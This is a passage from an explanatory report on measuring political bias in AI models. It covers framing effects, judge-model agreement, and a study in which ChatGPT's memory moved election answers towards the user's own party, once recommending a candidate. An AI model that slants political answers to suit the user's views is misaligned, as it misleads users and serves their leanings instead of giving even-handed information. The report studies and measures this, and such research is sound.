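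Across both formats, changing the term moved the stance by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the premise moved it by 1.14. Changing the term alone reversed the side taken in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. All 40 combinations of model, format and type of change showed a statistically clear shift towards the position the wording conveyed, though two no longer did after the researchers allowed for similarities between questions on the same topic.

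Premises had a particularly strong effect on free text, so longer answers did not protect against framing. The premise result is harder to interpret, though, because the opposing prompts made different claims. Someone can consistently accept that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy. Changing the term for a policy is the cleaner test because the policy itself stays the same.

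Information about the user can also slant a model's answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts just before the November midterms. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two judge models rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans).

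With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The researchers separated this small shift from ordinary variation by comparing two answers given under the same setting. A few shifts were much larger. For example, one Democrat who asked about the Michigan Senate race got a neutral answer without memory and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it. Only two of the 576 answers to questions about how to vote made an outright recommendation. A questionnaire about which candidate the model prefers would miss the differences in emphasis that users see.

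### Averages and judges

An average near zero can hide opposite slants in graded text, as it can in ratings. Grok's score of −0.46 on a third legal gender, which looks like mild opposition, is an average over 74 texts, of which 12 supported the proposal, 25 were neutral and 37 opposed it. Eleven texts presented only arguments in favour and 20 only arguments against, so a user could get a text that was one-sided in either direction, depending on the kind of text they requested.

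The same can happen across issues, for example when a model takes a green position in texts about climate and a tough one in texts about crime. Publishing the share of texts under each label for each issue would prevent both misunderstandings.

Every figure also depends on who assigns the labels. In Faulborn and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled the same 264 answers, and their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The Swedish team prepared 540 texts for two people to label but released its results before finishing that check, so the accuracy of Gemini's labels in Swedish is unknown.

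Judge models agree with one another more often than people do. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But most pairs pass, which makes agreement easy. The six models' average score was 89.5%. Two judges who each passed that share of pairs at random would agree on

$$0.895^2 + 0.105^2 \approx 0.81$$

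or 81% of them. The judges did better than that, though by less than 92% suggests. Greater agreement between models isn't necessarily greater accuracy either, since models with similar training may share the same blind spots.

The judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this to different interpretations of the instructions. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The grading method also differed. Anthropic took Claude's grades from its next-token probabilities, but these were not available for GPT-5, which had to write out its grades. Anthropic therefore could not set exactly the same threshold for both.
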